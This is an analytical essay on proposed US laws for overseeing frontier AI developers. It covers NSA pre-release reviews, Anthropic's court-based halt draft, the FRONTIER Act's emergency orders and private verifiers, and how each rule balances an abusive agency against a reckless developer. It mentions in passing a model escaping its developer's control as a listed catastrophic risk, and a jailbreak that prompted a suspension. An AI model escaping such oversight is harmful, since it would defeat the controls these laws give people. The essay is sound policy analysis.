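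A model is also harder to inspect securely than a chemical plant, because inspectors could leave a data centre with a complete copy on a portable drive. Evidence is easier to hide, too. Under the convention, a state can keep inspectors outside a suspected site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. A chemical plant might still hold traces of what it made after that delay, but a developer could replace a model or delete its records within minutes. AI inspectors would therefore need commitments to the weights and protected copies of the logs from before they announced a visit.

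## How proposed laws limit the powers they create

Bills proposed in the US Congress would limit both the developers of frontier AI and those who oversee them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention limits both sides of an inspection. None had passed Congress by early December 2026, so nobody knows how well the limits would work.

The bills can be compared by how they would handle two cases: an agency that wants to hold back a safe model because its developer has annoyed the president, and a developer that wants to release a dangerous model before anyone can object. A good law would stop both, but rules that restrain the agency often make it easier for the developer to release a dangerous model.

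### The proposals and their status

The American AI Security Act would require the NSA to review powerful models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk. It went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, relies on private inspectors and gives the commerce secretary emergency powers. Its six sponsors, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July. By early September, the only action on it had been its referral to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including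 the independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Senator Mark Warner has introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A separate Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board and allow 45 days of access. By AISI's 2024 estimates, 21 days would probably be enough for automated tests and some manual work, while 45 would leave time for deeper tests.

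Anthropic's bill is still a draft, which the company has shared with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes the draft as early and private. California's proposals are at an even earlier stage. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for legislation that would set safety standards, require continuing oversight of developers and let the state respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026). These recommendations are not binding unless legislators enact them.

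In the table, "not reported" means that published summaries of a proposal don't cover the point, though its full text may.

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Secure A.I. Development Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The NSA | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | The NSA | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| How long access lasts | 30 days, extendable by 30 | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | Starts at least 21 days before release | Regular reviews; length not reported |
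| Who can stop a model | In effect the NSA, through its recommendations | The commerce secretary | Not reported | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what finding | Not reported; reviews cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | "Imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reported | Near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
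| Court review | Not reported | After a final order; constitutional claims at any time | Not reported | Before any halt |
| If the agency misses its deadline | The developer may release | The order lapses | Not reported | Not reported |
| How secrets are protected | Not reported | Security rules for verifiers, redactions, exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Not reported | Developers must secure weights; evaluators' duties not reported |

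### A review with a deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would then have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before first releasing the model and again before deploying any substantially modified version.

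The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could extend the review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could release the model.

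Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that deals with the NSA. In June he complained that President Trump's voluntary testing order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He also argues that private testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

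The deadline gives a disfavoured company some protection. If each week of delay costs a developer $100 million, a full 60-day review costs about $860 million, but the developer can plan for it. However, the deadline limits only the NSA's review, not the total delay. If the agency finishes on time, on day 60, and recommends retraining that takes 90 days, the model comes out on day 150. A developer that makes four substantial modifications a year could also spend up to 240 days in reviews. The law would need a quick way to challenge a recommendation, and neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 mentions one.

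The bill would help most when a developer rushes to release a dangerous model with open weights, because a later order couldn't undo the release. It would help less with a model that a company uses only internally, such as the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, because the review comes before a release.

A developer might also answer the NSA's questions slowly so that the agency's deadline passes. Congress could suspend the deadline until the developer's file is complete, but then a hostile agency could keep declaring the file incomplete. One solution would be to give the agency five days to list what is missing and suspend the deadline only until the developer supplies those items.

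Whether to let a developer release a model when its review is late is a harder choice. Suppose the NSA does 50 reviews a year and misses the deadline in five, and that 5% of models are dangerous. Every four years, the rule would on average let through 19 safe models and one dangerous one unreviewed. Blocking models until their reviews are finished would be worthwhile if releasing the dangerous one did more harm than holding back the 19 safe ones. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, it probably would. But blocking them would also let an agency punish a company by doing nothing, so a law with this rule would need a court that could order the agency to decide.

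### A halt that only a judge can order

Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, developers could release models without waiting for approval, and the government would have to go to court to stop a release.

The draft bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, protect the weights and have at least one independent evaluator review the results. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

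The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

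Anthropic would gain from these limits. In June it disabled two models because of a letter from the Commerce Department. Under the draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge first. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak behind the order revealed only minor flaws, the department would probably have failed.

Anthropic's influence on such laws may also go beyond writing a draft. The market-news service Newsquawk relayed a July report by Punchbowl that disagreements with the company had held up a bill by senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The dispute was reportedly about whether the Commerce Department should have continuing powers to stop models. Court approval may still be a good idea, but lawmakers should get the threshold from someone other than a company the law would restrain.

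Of these proposals, the draft would best protect a company the government disfavours, because a developer would keep its model on the market while the government tried to prove its case. Judges can still defer to the government on national security. Appeals from a federal trial judge in Washington go to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

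The same protection also helps a developer that rushes out a dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator takes three days to report a danger, the department takes five to prepare its case and the judge takes two to rule. The model would stay available for ten days after the evaluator recognised the danger. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so most of the delay would come from gathering evidence. Congress could shorten the delay by letting the department use preliminary evidence to request a brief halt, with a full hearing a few days later.

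The narrow threshold leaves out some serious dangers. A model that was almost certain to cause 40 deaths would fall below it. If Baker Botts describes the three listed sources of danger correctly, they don't include chemical weapons, so a model that could help make nerve gas would fall below it too. They also omit AI that speeds up AI development, which Anthropic's June framework lists as a catastrophic risk.

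Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by leading developers has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the draft covers harm a model could foreseeably cause, so a judge could halt a model that hasn't caused any yet. The summary doesn't say how likely the harm must be. If the law required a 50% chance, the government could almost never prove its case in time, while a 0.1% requirement might cover every frontier model.

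### Orders that take effect before a court can rule

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a similar numerical threshold but would let the commerce secretary act without asking a judge. The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would therefore cover dangers inside a developer's laboratory that a review before release would miss.

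The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and would take effect when the developer received it. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary stated in writing that there was no time. The developer could then apply for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide.

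A provisional order would expire after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

These expiry dates help a disfavoured company, but apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary who wanted to hurt a company could block its model and let the order expire without a court ever reviewing the facts. Even if the developer applied for a hearing on the day it received the order, the delay could last 37 days, about twice as long as the suspension of Fable 5.

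Under the bill, the secretary couldn't issue another provisional order against similar activity without materially different facts. Congress would also receive a copy of each order within three days. But the duty to publish covers only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might not see the reasons for a short suspension. Requiring a judge to confirm a provisional order within a week would mostly fix this problem, and little protection would be lost because the order would stay in force until the judge ruled.

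After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but it would have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is much harder than showing that the model was probably safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove the danger, so the two bills could lead to different results on the same evidence.

The word "imminent" also limits the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed harms. A secretary could argue that a risk is present today even if the harm might be years away. According to Baker Botts' summary, Anthropic's draft requires a near-term risk.

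The secretary could act within hours against a developer that rushes out a dangerous model, but might not find out about the danger in time. The bill requires no approval before release, and only "very large" developers need a private verifier. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A newcomer that had spent $8 billion could release its first frontier model without a verifier reviewing it, although it would still need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety plan.

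Penalties have to exceed the profit from ignoring an order. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty is up to $10 million a day, but a delay that costs a developer $100 million a week costs about $14 million a day. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more. The Secure A.I. Development Act has a similar problem. Its minimum fine is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, according to PolicyRisk, while waiting 21 days would cost the same developer $300 million.

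Expiry dates also create a risk, because officials have to prepare a new finding about four times a year for a model that stays dangerous, and the model can return if they miss a renewal. This is a reasonable tradeoff for preventing a forgotten or vindictive order from lasting for years, provided that the department has enough staff.

### Closing the other routes

The FRONTIER Act also tries to stop officials from falling back on older powers such as export controls. Its emergency procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

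The protection depends on why officials act. They could say they were keeping technology from foreigners or enforcing a contract, and not mention catastrophe. A judge would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. That decision could take months, since two courts have already disagreed about the Pentagon's motives towards Anthropic.

Anthropic's draft seems broader, since it would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. That would be harder to evade but could also block restrictions unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as sanctions against a foreign buyer. Neither approach would stop an official from quietly asking a company to wait.

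Both bills would also override some state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" spares laws already in force, such as California's SB 53. Much of what California recommended in November, including continuing oversight, could fall within these areas. A state power to stop a model in an emergency isn't clearly in any of them, and the bill's ban on other routes applies only to federal officials. A state might therefore still be able to issue an emergency order against a disfavoured company, or against one with political allies in Washington.

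An earlier draft by two of the same sponsors would have ended its override of state laws after three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date. An expiry date would make Congress look at how the federal system had worked before extending the override. But Congress might also let the override lapse through deadlock, and developers would then face a mixture of state rules that nobody had chosen.

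### Separating the people who test, decide and review

If one official chooses the testers, evaluates their findings and hears the appeals, a company that has offended that official has no one else to appeal to. The FRONTIER Act appears to divide these jobs. Private verifiers inspect, an under secretary of commerce licenses the verifiers, the secretary issues orders, and judges review final orders.

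Within the Commerce Department, however, power is only weakly divided. The secretary appoints the under secretary and must consult that official before making a finding, but can ignore the advice. The secretary can also choose the officer who hears a developer's appeal. An independent hearing officer would be a simple improvement and need not lengthen the process.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, has a similar weakness. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The president appoints both of them as well as the homeland security secretary, and consultation doesn't give them a veto.

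Under Warner's bill, the officials who choose the members of an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would include the commerce secretary, the director of the national standards institute and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA (U.S. Senate, 2026). This brings in more expertise than a single official would have, but two of these three officials come from the Commerce Department, which includes the standards institute.

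Requiring two bodies to agree before halting a model would give a disfavoured company more protection, but it would also let more of the dangerous models through. If each body independently recognises 90% of dangerous models, they would agree to stop only 81%. A law could avoid much of this loss by letting either body impose a halt of a few days and requiring both to agree to extend it.

Separating the roles also gives more organizations access to sensitive information. The FRONTIER Act makes developers and verifiers keep unredacted assessments and supporting material for at least five years, so a verifier with several clients would accumulate an archive of their weaknesses. State attorneys general can also ask to receive reports, although one clause entitles them only to redacted copies. Developers may set security rules for verifiers, but the rules must be narrow, and the verifier has to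 disclose any serious limit on its access. Warner's bill would create fewer archives, but the NSA would hold the model weights, which are a more valuable target.

### Private overseers

Dean Ball, who criticised the June order, has proposed keeping the government further from individual release decisions. The government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The government could withdraw authorisation from a body that ignored violations.

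This would make it harder to punish a disfavoured company. An official couldn't block the company's model directly, and the company could switch overseers if one treated it unfairly. The official could still threaten to withdraw an overseer's authorisation, so the law would need to restrict the reasons for doing so.

A developer in a hurry could get round the system much more easily. It could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits, which might not deter a company that expected a large profit or was close to bankruptcy. Or it could sign up with the most lenient overseer. Even if four out of five overseers were strict, every developer could choose the fifth, so the effective standard would be the lowest the government tolerated. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the issuers whose securities they rated chose and paid them.

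Supporters of independent verification think competition can improve standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verification, says AI moves faster than any law and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. He wants them to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The FRONTIER Act adopts much of this idea but makes verification compulsory for the largest developers.

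It also has several safeguards against lenient verifiers. Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide an unfavourable one from the government. The under secretary can order another assessment to check the findings, and must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the secretary within 72 hours.

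But developers would still choose their verifiers, and the bill has no rule on when they may replace one. It bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the annual audit, but leaves the equivalent rule for verifiers to later regulations. The standard is also flexible. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier that wanted to please a client could estimate the benefits generously.

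Verifiers would also face little accountability in court. Ball proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be immune. Few small firms would assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage without some protection, but protection this broad would leave losing its licence as the main risk for a careless verifier.

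The government would therefore need enough experts to notice careless work. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the earlier draft that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action thought it riskier not to use private verifiers. Both could be right, because the government can't easily hire as many specialists as the industry employs, but it could hire enough to repeat a sample of the assessments.

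If the under secretary assigned verifiers at random, they would lose most of their incentive to please developers. But a biology specialist would sometimes be sent to assess a hacking model, unless the draw were limited to qualified firms. Random assignment would also work only if the draw were actually random, because an official who could choose the verifier could send the harshest one to a company that had annoyed the president.
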